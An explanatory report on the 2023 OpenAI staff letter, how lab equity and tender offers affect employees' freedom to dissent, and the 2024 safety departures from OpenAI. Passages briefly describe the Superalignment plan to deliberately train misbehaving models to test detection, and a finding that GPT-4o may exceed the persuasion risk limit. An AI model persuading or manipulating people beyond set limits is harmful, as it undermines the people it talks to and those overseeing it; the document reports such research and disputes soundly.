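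Signing the letter did not necessarily mean having confidence in Altman. According to Hao's book, Murati signed first. She later testified that Altman had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her and others (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Sutskever, who also signed, had written the memo against Altman. Since the two executives who had supplied most of the case against him signed, many less senior employees may also have signed despite doubts.

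The letter itself best supports anger at the board as the signers' motive. They criticized the directors' conduct at length and said little in praise of Altman. They had watched the board remove their chief executive without an explanation, change its choice of replacement within two days and, as they understood it, tell managers that the company could be allowed to die. The anger extended beyond the signers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who refused to sign, agreed that the board should have resigned.

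The letter is a public document that its organisers wrote to get their demands met, though, and blaming the process was a good way to unite people who disagreed about Altman, since anyone could accept that the directors had handled the firing badly. So anger probably does more to explain why so many people found the letter easy to sign than why they felt they had to.

Of the explanations for the staff's behaviour, fear that the company would collapse has the strongest support from later testimony. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* quotes Sutskever as saying in court, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed". Toner, who was on the other side, gave nearly the same explanation. She said people inside the company heard early on that they had two options, Altman's immediate return with a board of his choosing or the destruction of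 OpenAI. She thought this was false, and the eventual compromise was neither. But she understood why people who loved their team or did not want to lose their job went along.

The fear of collapse reinforced itself, as in a bank run. Each employee had more reason to leave if everyone else was leaving, so every signature made a collapse more likely if the board refused, even when the signer meant to save OpenAI. By Monday, customers were asking Anthropic and other rivals about alternatives, and competitors were trying to poach researchers. Employees could conclude that bringing Altman back was the quickest way to prevent a collapse whether or not they liked him.

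Staff also faced peer pressure, though it is harder to measure. Aschenbrenner said there was pressure to sign, and The Irish Times reported that staff pressed Sutskever to change sides over the weekend. The first few hundred signers took some risk. By the time 600 people had signed, another signature added almost nothing to the threat, and people who hadn't signed were starting to stand out. The last hundred or so signatures are therefore the weakest evidence of what people believed.

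Toner went further and said that employees were afraid of Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Not having signed would be unpleasant if he came back. She was defending her own decision to fire him, and she gave no names. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI #8* how many non-signers had left within six months. This may suggest that the company froze them out, but people who disliked OpenAI's direction would have been less likely to sign and more likely to leave even if nobody had mistreated them.

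The suspicion that staff signed for money comes from the letter's timing, during a tender offer in which investors would buy OpenAI employees' shares at a set price. Thrive and possibly others had offered to buy at a company valuation of $86 billion, and the sale was due to close at the start of December. Fortune (2023) reported that the money had not arrived and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. Thrive, which was about to buy the employees' shares, was also leading the investors' campaign to bring him back. Toner listed the sale as one reason some employees fell in line.

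Money explains why employees demanded Altman's return better than it explains why they threatened to leave. Fortune noted that they would probably have lost the share sale if they had moved to Microsoft, so those who stood to gain most from his return also risked the most by carrying out the threat. The sale also can't explain every signature, because 747 of 770 employees signed, and they must have included recent hires with little or nothing to sell. Sutskever, whose stake was worth about $7 billion by 2026, testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity, but a witness is unlikely to say otherwise.

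Fear that OpenAI would collapse probably led the most employees to sign, and the share sale gave many of them more to lose. Loyalty mattered most among the senior researchers who acted first. The secrecy around the firing also helped the letter gain support, because employees who might have sided with the board had no argument to make to colleagues.

### The safety staff

Employees concerned about safety still signed the letter, and Sutskever is the clearest case. He was one of the leaders of the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under human control, and he told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe advanced AI. He signed because he thought the alternative was worse. Only about 23 employees had not signed by Monday night, so many of those working on safety must have signed too, unless OpenAI had very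 few of them.

Aschenbrenner, who was on the same team, is the best documented of those who refused to sign. He objected to details of the letter, particularly its call for the board to resign without a requirement that the new one be independent. The signers did ask for two "lead independent directors", but he presumably thought this was not enough. His worry was sensible, because both names came from the letter and its signers had no obvious way to ensure that the other seats went to people who would stand up to Altman. His disagreement was narrow, since he had no wish to keep the existing board and only wanted a new one that could still restrain the chief executive.

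No group of safety employees publicly defended the firing that weekend. Safety employees may have thought it was a mistake, kept quiet out of caution, or had too little information to know that safety was involved.

### Whether it was a dispute about safety

At the time there were reasons to think the firing was about safety. Fortune (2023) relayed a Bloomberg report that Altman and Sutskever had disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI and how to reduce its harms. But the board had not mentioned safety in its explanation. The new board later hired a law firm to investigate, and the published summary attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust. According to the summary, as quoted by Fortune (2024), the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", nor from worries about the pace of development or the company's finances.

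The review came from a board that had reason to want the matter closed, and OpenAI published only a summary, but the review's conclusion is mostly consistent with what the former directors have said. In testimony reported by Fortune (2026), Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, with no single cause. She also said the firing was unrelated to the substance of a policy paper she had written, which Altman disliked for being too kind to Anthropic. Her complaint was that he had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

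The two accounts differ over what a breakdown of trust means. At an ordinary company, a chief executive who misleads the board is a management problem. OpenAI's directors were supposed to judge whether its technology was safe, and they depended on Altman for most of what they knew. If he gave them false information about safety reviews, they could not do that job, whether or not any particular product was dangerous. Murati's testimony also suggests that trust was a safety issue. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reported her concerns about Altman's record on safety, including what he had told her about the review GPT-4 Turbo needed. McCauley said the directors doubted that they were exercising meaningful oversight just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

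Employees had none of this information, so very few of them can have deliberately chosen profit over safety. They were choosing between a leader they knew and three outside directors who would not explain themselves, with their jobs and in many cases a large payment at risk. They also accused the board of betraying the mission, so it would be wrong to conclude that they did not care about it.

Whatever the signers intended, the letter showed that the board could not use its one strong power over Altman, firing him, without the staff's consent. Investors could have threatened the directors with lawsuits, but only employees could threaten to leave them with an empty company. Staff might one day use this veto for safety, for instance if a future board tried to remove a careful chief executive for being too slow. It would be much harder to use against a chief executive who wanted to go faster.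 In 2023, Microsoft and Thrive wanted what the signers wanted, and granting it cost the company nothing. If 700 people threatened to leave unless OpenAI delayed a profitable model by six months, its investors would oppose them, and they might struggle to find a buyer for the whole team.

The letter also made the next board's job harder. Directors who come to distrust Altman now have to expect that most of the staff may leave with him, so they need much better evidence and more allies inside the company before they act. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI during the crisis, testified that she thought the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they had replaced.

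## Equity, vesting and tender offers, 2023 to 2026

The share sale that OpenAI's staff stood to lose in November 2023 went through early in 2024, after Altman's return. OpenAI has run three more since then, and Anthropic ran its own before it went public in November 2026. These sales changed the financial risk to employees of objecting. Unsold shares give them a reason to protect the company's value, while money from past sales makes it easier to resign. Most long-serving staff at both companies now have plenty of both.

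### How labs pay staff in equity

Labs pay employees in salary and equity, which comes in several forms. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so someone with an option at $3 gains $80 if the share reaches $83. A stock unit is a promise of a share once the employee has met certain conditions. For years OpenAI used its own form of equity, the profit participation unit, which entitled the holder to part of future profits.

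The employee earns the grant gradually, through vesting. A common schedule runs for four years with a one-year cliff. On a grant worth $1.2 million, someone who leaves after eleven months gets nothing, someone who leaves after a year keeps $300,000, and the rest vests monthly. Companies usually add new grants over time, so a valued employee nearly always has unvested equity.

In April 2025 OpenAI cut its vesting cliff, the wait before any shares vest, from a year to six months. That December, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was dropping the cliff for new staff so that they could take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested. A recruit who criticises a launch in their second month therefore has a little less to lose. OpenAI was probably thinking more about recruitment than dissent, and the change does not help someone who has been there for three years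 and has a large grant still to vest.

Employees who leave a lab lose their unvested equity, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from one in 2026. They are supposed to keep their vested equity, but until 2024 OpenAI threatened to cancel it for departing employees who would not sign its exit agreement.

Even vested shares are hard to sell while a company is private, so an employee with millions of dollars in stock can still have trouble buying a house. The shares don't trade on an exchange, US securities law restricts their resale, and the company's contracts usually let it block a transfer.

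### How a tender offer works

A tender offer gets round this. The company picks a period during which investors will buy shares from its staff at one set price, and it decides who may take part. The price usually comes from a recent or simultaneous funding round. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic, while planning its 2026 sale, was discussing the same valuation with the investors in its next round.

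The rules of OpenAI's stock sale in late 2024 favored current employees over former ones. SoftBank agreed to buy $1.6 billion of stock at $210 a share, although OpenAI had said that up to $2 billion was eligible. Fortune (2024) reported that eligible current employees could each sell up to $10 million. Former employees could count on selling only $2 million each, and whether they could sell more depended on how many people took part.

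These rules gave the company leverage over people simply because they had left. A researcher with $10 million of fully vested shares who resigned before the sale risked being able to sell only a fifth of them. Nobody needed to threaten that researcher, because the rules already favoured people who stayed. And since a private company decides whether to hold another sale, a former employee who had criticised it could not be sure of a later chance to sell.

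### The sales so far

| Sale | Valuation | Amount staff sold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2024 | about $86 billion | not disclosed |
| OpenAI, late 2024 | $157 billion | about $1.5 billion |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | $852 billion | about $7 billion |
| Anthropic, begun February 2026 | $350 billion | less than $6 billion |

OpenAI's October 2025 share sale was the first very large one. It valued the company at $500 billion, up from $300 billion earlier that year, and the buyers included Thrive Capital, SoftBank, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and T. Rowe Price, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valuation Reaches $500 Billion, Topping Musk’s SpaceX* (2025). The sale was open to current and former staff who had held their shares for more than two years. Newsio (2025) reported that OpenAI had authorised up to $10.3 billion, so staff sold only about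 two-thirds of the authorised amount.

More than 600 people sold, which makes an average of about $11 million each. OpenAI had raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million, and about 75 sellers reached it, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender*. Those 75 must have taken around $2.25 billion, a third of the total. (Particle.news gives a valuation of $400 billion for the same sale, which conflicts with Bloomberg, so its other figures may not be exact either.)

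In August 2026 OpenAI staff sold about $7 billion more in shares. 李 reported in *IPO前再套现* that OpenAI had planned the sale in March, when it raised $122 billion from investors. Сарычева describes it in *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд* as a buyout by OpenAI itself. If so, the company spent its own cash to let employees sell, a sign of how much it wanted to keep them happy.

Anthropic let current and former staff with at least a year's service sell shares to outside investors, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*. The investors wanted $6 billion of stock but got less, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation* attributes to employees keeping their shares ahead of the stock market listing. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to Wilson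 (2026), *AI liquidity*, and OpenAI's August sale raised the total to roughly $21 billion.

### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic's IPO prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, gives the first detailed look at what an AI lab's staff own. The shares were offered at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and began trading on 19 November. In *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, Cameron (2026) reports from the filings that employees held around 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion other awards.

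*Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) put the combined holding of about 5,300 employees at $232 billion. That is nearly $44 million each, but the average is misleading because early staff own much more than recent recruits. Cameron relayed an estimate that up to 2,800 people hold more than $10 million and 600 hold more than $100 million, which would leave almost half the company with less than $10 million. The figures also seem to include some former employees, so the true average for current staff is lower.

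Companies that list normally ask insiders to sign a lock-up, a promise not to sell for some months, so that heavy selling doesn't push down the share price. Anthropic let its non-founder staff and directors sell up to about 315 million shares from the first day of trading. *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that this was capped at 10% of the group's locked-up holdings. More shares become available on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, and another 1.7 billion after the annual results, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders have to wait up to a year.

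OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US securities regulator in June 2026, so it has published nothing comparable. Sarycheva reported that the company's listing may slip to 2027.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), employees who own ordinary Class A shares get one vote per share, but the seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single special share, so employees cannot outvote them. Employees other than the founders also receive Class E stock, which has no monetary value and, according to the filing, carries a vote "only on certain limited matters".

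Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can appoint most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In 2023 OpenAI's staff and chief executive defeated a board whose members held no shares by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, Anthropic's staff and founders could outvote the trustees. But the founders would need employees' support, and staff who thought the trustees were right could refuse. That would be a real check, though it would depend on people with tens of millions of dollars in shares siding with the trustees against the founders.

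### A worked example

Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 a year and holds equity worth $3 million at OpenAI's $86 billion valuation. The engineer would lose $2.7 million, or nine years' pay, if the company collapsed and lost 90% of its value, and $300,000, or one year's pay, if a safety delay cut the valuation by 10%.

At $500 billion the same stake is worth about $17.4 million. The real figure would be lower because of dilution, which shrinks each existing share's portion of the company when new shares are issued. The 10% delay now costs $1.74 million, or almost six years' pay. At $852 billion it costs close to $3 million, or ten years' pay. The engineer's job and salary are the same, and their opinions about safety may be too, but acting on those opinions costs ten times as much as it did in 2023.

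Equity can also make employees more careful, because a disaster would reduce its value. An engineer who holds $3 million in equity and cares only about money might face a safety delay that would certainly cost them $300,000 but could prevent a collapse that would wipe out the other $2.7 million. They should support the delay if it lowers the chance of collapse by more than about 11 percentage points, which few safety delays would do. The calculation also counts only harm to the company, and the harms that most worry safety researchers would fall mainly on people outside it.

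Selling shares does not change the break-even point of one in nine, because an engineer who has sold half of the stake loses half as much from the delay and half as much from the collapse. But both losses matter less to them after the sale. An engineer who sells half at the $500 billion valuation receives $8.7 million before tax, which is 29 years of salary, and a 10% fall would cost them about $870,000 on the remaining shares. With that much money, they can accept the loss and act on their conscience.

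### Does equity keep people quiet?

The usual argument is that staff with valuable shares will not do anything to hurt the share price. The worked example overstates this effect because it ignores how rarely one employee's signature on a letter decides whether a company delays a model. If signing raises the chance of a delay by one in a thousand, and a delay would cut the share price by 10%, an engineer with $3 million in equity loses $300 on average by signing. That shouldn't stop anybody who cares about the issue. This is the reverse of Kovarik's problem of the replaceable employee, since an employee who has little effect on the outcome also has little money to lose by trying to change it.

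Vesting is a much bigger deterrent. Suppose half of the $3 million has not vested, and signing brings a 10% risk of dismissal. The engineer's expected loss is then $150,000, which is 500 times the expected loss from the share price. The signer also bears that loss alone, whereas all shareholders bear a fall in the company's value. A tender offer doesn't reduce this loss, because people can only sell what has vested.

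Equity probably discourages open dissent mostly because employees fear losing their grants. A company could remove much of that fear at modest cost by promising to protect the unvested shares of anyone dismissed for raising a safety concern. The share price may matter more for collective action. A letter from two-thirds of the staff could well delay a launch, and each person has to decide whether they want that, given what it might do to the value of their shares. The share price may also affect what people believe, since it is uncomfortable to think that the source of your wealth is dangerous, and easy to find clever colleagues who say it isn't.

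But the sales have also made some people rich enough that no employer has much hold over them. The average seller in October 2025 received about $11 million, more than 36 years of the hypothetical engineer's salary. The people who sold most were presumably early and senior staff, whose departure would hurt the company most and whose warnings the press would take most seriously. If a few of them decide they have enough money, the lab loses its main means of keeping them quiet. Poorer colleagues who agree with them still have to think about a mortgage and, in the US, often a work visa.

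Wealth might instead lead people to leave quietly. Someone with $11 million who is unhappy with the company's direction can retire or start something new, and avoid a public argument with former friends. In Hirschman's terms, cash makes exit easier and so may weaken voice. A company might prefer this, since a quiet, comfortable ex-employee is less trouble than a worried employee who has to stay.

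### Pledges to give equity away

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme. The company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer staff, according to Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The article cites an estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares at $95 a share. Shareholders bear the programme's cost, which Anthropic reported to prospective investors as a non-cash expense, according to Weinberg in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

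Employees who plan to give their shares away have no selfish stake in the price of those shares, which should make it easier for them to speak up, but they may still want the price to stay high for the sake of the charities. If a long-serving employee pledges $10 million, the match brings the total going to charity to $40 million, all of it in Anthropic stock until somebody sells. A 10% fall in the share price then takes $4 million from the causes the employee cares about most. Someone willing to give up a second house to slow down AI may find it harder to give up several million dollars' worth of malaria nets. The share price may therefore influence the most altruistic staff at least as strongly as anyone else, and they may feel less guilty about it.

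This effect weakens once the charity sells the shares, and it disappears for people who think slowing AI down does more good than the donations. Some of the money will also go to groups that study AI safety or campaign for regulation, which may restrain labs more than the donors could from inside. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, fund AI safety among other causes through their grantmaker, Coefficient Giving. They moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to Pollard. Particle.news reported that many OpenAI workers put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give an immediate tax benefit and pay out later.

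Anthropic's seven founders have made the largest promise, pledging 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. A founder can donate 98% of their stake and still help decide how the group's controlling share votes, as Sataua (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. If the founders follow through, they will have much less personal money depending on any particular launch than executives normally do.

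### What staff did after selling

Nobody has published a comparison of resignations or protests among people who sold shares and people who did not, which would be needed to properly answer whether selling affects either. The available evidence is mostly about timing and how much people chose to sell.

Several safety researchers left OpenAI in the months after the early-2024 sale, and some criticised the company publicly. The timing is consistent with the idea that money frees people to leave or speak out, but it doesn't prove much, because they also had other reasons to go and might have left over their objections even without the money. In July 2026 employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic signed a petition for controls on the pace of AI development. By then staff at both companies had sold billions of dollars of stock, but they still held far more.

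The companies seem to think that sales help them keep staff. The October 2025 sale was meant to retain employees, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI now worth $500 billion* (2025). That makes sense if the danger is a rival offering money that people can spend now. The two-year holding rule also gave newer staff a reason to stay until they could sell. OpenAI would probably not have raised the limit to $30 million per person if it had expected sellers to quit or turn against it.

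Staff also sold less than they could have. OpenAI's employees left more than $3 billion of the authorised amount unsold in 2025, which people inside the company took as a vote of confidence, according to Newsio. Anthropic's employees sold less than investors wanted to buy. At a $350 billion valuation, $6 billion is about 1.7% of the company, and staff still held roughly 15% at the listing. Ignoring dilution, they had therefore sold no more than about a tenth of their combined stake. They were betting that the price would rise, and the valuation later more than quadrupled. People who mainly wanted the freedom to leave would probably have sold more.

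Still, the share of their equity someone sells is a poor guide to how free they feel. A person with $50 million who sells a tenth has $5 million, which is enough to live on for life, so selling more would add little to their independence. The people with the least freedom are recent recruits who have valuable unvested grants and no savings, and who have not been able to sell in a tender offer.

The closest academic evidence comes from ordinary companies. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines American firms that misstated their accounts. While misreporting, these firms granted more stock options to ordinary employees than similar firms did, and those that granted the most were more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations. That supports the view that equity discourages employees from speaking out. But exposing accounting fraud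 reliably causes a steep fall in the share price, so these employees had an unusually clear reason to stay silent. A warning about a risky AI model often doesn't change the price, and some investors might even take it as proof that the technology is powerful.

Market swings may also make staff less sensitive to the cost of a delay. Anthropic's shares fell almost 10%, from $97.17 at the close of their first day to $87.64 at the close two trading days later. The average employee lost about $5 million on paper, the same proportion as in the worked example, although no one had asked for a delay.

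The end of Anthropic's lock-up could provide a better test. Most of its staff hold fortunes that they mostly can't sell until spring 2027. If unsold equity keeps people quiet, public objections and protest resignations should increase after that, mainly from people who have sold. Ordinary retirements will probably increase too, so what people say when they leave will be more informative than how many leave.

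## The safety departures from OpenAI in 2024

Safety researchers began leaving OpenAI early in 2024, around the time of the $86 billion share sale. By the end of the year the company had lost the leaders of two safety teams and disbanded both teams. The researchers left one at a time, and several did not criticize the company. The most concrete complaint came from the Superalignment team. People close to the team said it never received the computing power OpenAI had publicly promised.

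### The promise of 20%

OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led it. Developers train current models partly by having people judge their answers, and Sutskever and Leike wrote in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that this would fail once the systems became too capable for people to supervise. They wanted to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, and then run it on a huge scale. To test their methods, they planned to deliberately train some models to misbehave and see whether the methods detected it.

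This kind of research needs a lot of computer chips, so OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike called that "not a small amount" in a tweet quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, interviewed six people familiar with the team, who all said it never got close to 20%. It had an ordinary budget, which managers reset every quarter, and they routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on the refusals. OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions. Nobody has published the team's actual share, so outsiders can't say how far short it fell. Kahn's sources were anonymous and some may have had a grudge, but Leike said under his own name that the team had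 sometimes been "struggling for compute".

A company that meant to keep the promise would probably not have kept refusing the team's requests, but OpenAI could argue that it never technically broke it. "Secured to date" fixed the amount at what the company had in July 2023, so if OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in a year, the promised 20% would be only 5% of the new total. OpenAI also promised the computing power to the research problem, and expected other teams to contribute to that work. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had explained how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The team lasted ten months, so on that last reading the largest share was never due.

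Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's chip shortage began. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI and the team lost the only person with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another said that the team had been short of chips from the beginning. Both accounts could be true, and in either case the team depended on an executive's support. Palazzolo, in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, described Superalignment as intended to be a check on the researchers developing OpenAI's AI, but a team that has to ask the company's leaders for every chip is badly placed to restrain them.

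### Who left, and what they said

William Saunders, a research engineer, resigned in February. He later said on a podcast that he had seen a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet launch dates.

In April OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, reportedly for leaking information (Fortune, 2024). In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comments after checking it for anything sensitive. He had also sent board members a memo warning that OpenAI was poorly protected against foreign spies, and he said managers told him the memo was a major reason for the firing. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Since he admits sharing the document, the dispute is over whether it was confidential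 and whether OpenAI would have fired him for sharing it if he had not complained to the board.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, also left in April and refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust" in the leadership's ability to responsibly handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. He had been thinking of leaving before the board fired Altman, and the removal of three safety-minded directors convinced him to go.

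Sutskever and Leike resigned on 14 May. In a warm farewell, Sutskever said he trusted OpenAI to develop AGI safely and for people's benefit. He had an obvious reason to leave besides safety, since he had voted to fire the chief executive and had not worked there for six months. He then founded the company Safe Superintelligence. Nolan (2025) noted in January 2025 that he had still not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety.

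Leike at first wrote only "I resigned". Three days later he explained why in a series of posts, which Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for some time, and he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He thought OpenAI should put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models. He ended by asking the remaining employees to change the culture, and soon joined Anthropic.

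OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team that week and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other groups. John Schulman, a co-founder, took over the alignment work. In August he left for Anthropic too. He said he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI. Even so, OpenAI had lost its head of alignment and his replacement within three months.

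Murati and McGrew resigned on the same day in September. Some news coverage counted Murati among the safety departures, which seems doubtful. Her spokesperson denied that the pressure to release models had played any part in her decision, and both she and McGrew had been involved in refusing chips to the Superalignment team.

Miles Brundage, the senior adviser for AGI readiness, left in October after more than six years. *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* gave milder reasons than Leike's. Brundage had come to find OpenAI's limits on what he could publish too restrictive, though he thought some limits were reasonable. He wanted to be less biased, and to seem less biased, when advising on policy. He had also already told the executives and the board what he thought they needed to do. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, but still encouraged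 most people who could work at OpenAI to do so.

Brundage may have had other reasons for leaving. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, noted that OpenAI had gradually narrowed Brundage's job while it hired senior policy people from government and business, and guessed that losing his economics team to one of them finally prompted him to leave. OpenAI split up the rest of his AGI Readiness team when he left. Its staff could look for other jobs in the company, but Rosie Campbell, a team member, testified that she did not see a suitable one, The Mendocino Voice reported.

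Saunders, Kokotajlo and Leike all blamed OpenAI's leaders, while Sutskever, Schulman and Brundage were polite about them. The last three may have been sincere, but they may also have wanted to stay on good terms with a company in which they still held shares.

### Kokotajlo's count

In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and that about 16 remained. Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported the figures and named ten who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman. Adding Kokotajlo, Saunders, Aschenbrenner and two more from The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* brings the total to fifteen. Some of the fifteen may not have been among Kokotajlo's 30, but his estimate is at least plausible.

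The count comes from Kokotajlo alone, four months after he left, and OpenAI did not confirm it. It depends on who is considered to be working on AGI safety, and Kokotajlo said that some members of the old Superalignment team were doing similar work elsewhere in the company. He did not give a normal rate of turnover for comparison, and researchers at AI labs change jobs often. He could only guess at most people's motives.

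The claim also became broader when others repeated it. In October, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) wrote in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* that nearly half of OpenAI's "safety researchers" had resigned in six months. Kokotajlo had counted only those working on long-term risks, and many other employees worked on the safety of existing products.

The count is more worrying, though, because OpenAI grew from fewer than 800 employees in November 2023 to almost 1,800 by the following October. If Kokotajlo was roughly right, his group fell from about 4% of the staff to about 1%, and much of that drop came from hiring people for other jobs.

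### Testing GPT-4o

Leike resigned the day after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could talk and interpret images. It was the first major model that OpenAI put through its new Preparedness Framework, a set of tests for catastrophic risks such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The testers had one week, according to the Washington Post, or nine days, according to Kahn and colleagues, who reported that people worked more than 20 hours a day during that time.

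According to Kahn and colleagues' sources, OpenAI hurried to launch on 13 May because Google planned to present new AI features at its developer conference on 14 May. OpenAI denied this and said that its release dates depend only on its internal safety and readiness processes.

Safety staff pleaded with Murati for more time, one source said. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, over the commercial teams' objections, but this time she told them the date could not change. If the source is right, safety staff had been able to delay some earlier launches without writing a letter or resigning, but they could not delay this one, when waiting would have let a competitor get the headlines. This account rests on one anonymous source, who did not name the launches Murati had delayed.

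Other employees told the Post that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one said. They expected GPT-4o to pass, but they were upset to see managers treat the tests as an afterthought, an attitude that would matter a great deal with a model that might fail.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team said that a week was enough to finish the tests but admitted that the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed beforehand and arranged for human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested.

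The fallback was a sensible precaution, but it also suggests that the launch date was nearly fixed, because even a bad result would have changed only which version OpenAI launched. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. The week in May was only part of the testing. OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers access to versions of the model from early March to late June, although some of their testing took place after the model's public release.

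After the launch, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the company's limit for persuasion, meaning its ability to change people's minds or get them to do things. OpenAI had rated that risk "medium", the highest its rules allowed for a release, and the researcher thought it might be "high". The company said the later tests had a methodological flaw and that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely. That record is reassuring about obvious disasters but is weak evidence about persuasion, which can work without anybody noticing. Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement without the test data. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI later downgraded this category of risk. One critic called that a mistake, while a safety researcher at another organisation thought OpenAI could reasonably handle the problem through its terms of service.

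OpenAI would have lost some publicity and perhaps some customers by delaying a week, but safety staff could not get even that. They also lost the argument in September over o1, OpenAI's next major model. Kahn and colleagues reported that many of the teams under Murati thought o1 was not ready, but that Altman wanted to launch it quickly to impress investors in a new funding round and overruled them.

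### The Safety and Security Committee

On 21 May, four days after Leike's posts, OpenAI (2024) promised to allow "additional time for safety testing before major launches". A week later its board formed a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. OpenAI named directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman to lead it. Five senior employees also joined, including Schulman, who left the company before the 90 days were up.

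This first version could do little to restrain Altman, because it could only make recommendations to the board and he sat on both. In September, after the review, OpenAI removed him from the committee and made it independent, with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. On paper, the committee and the full board could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The committee reviewed o1's safety results, and Kolter and another member publicly defended the launch, siding with Altman against the staff who had objected. They may have been right about o1, but they gave those employees little reason to see the committee as an ally.

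The departures probably explain the timing of the committee. The board formed it eleven days after Leike's public criticism, and CNN ran its report under the headline *OpenAI announces new safety board after employee revolt*. OpenAI did not mention the resignations and linked the committee to the training of its next frontier model, which had just begun. It had also signed new safety commitments at a summit in Seoul that month, and it was facing criticism over its exit agreements and a ChatGPT voice that sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson. Without the departures, OpenAI might have set up something similar later in the year. The promise of more testing time probably resulted more from internal complaints about GPT-4o than from the departures, since the preparedness team was already rethinking its process.

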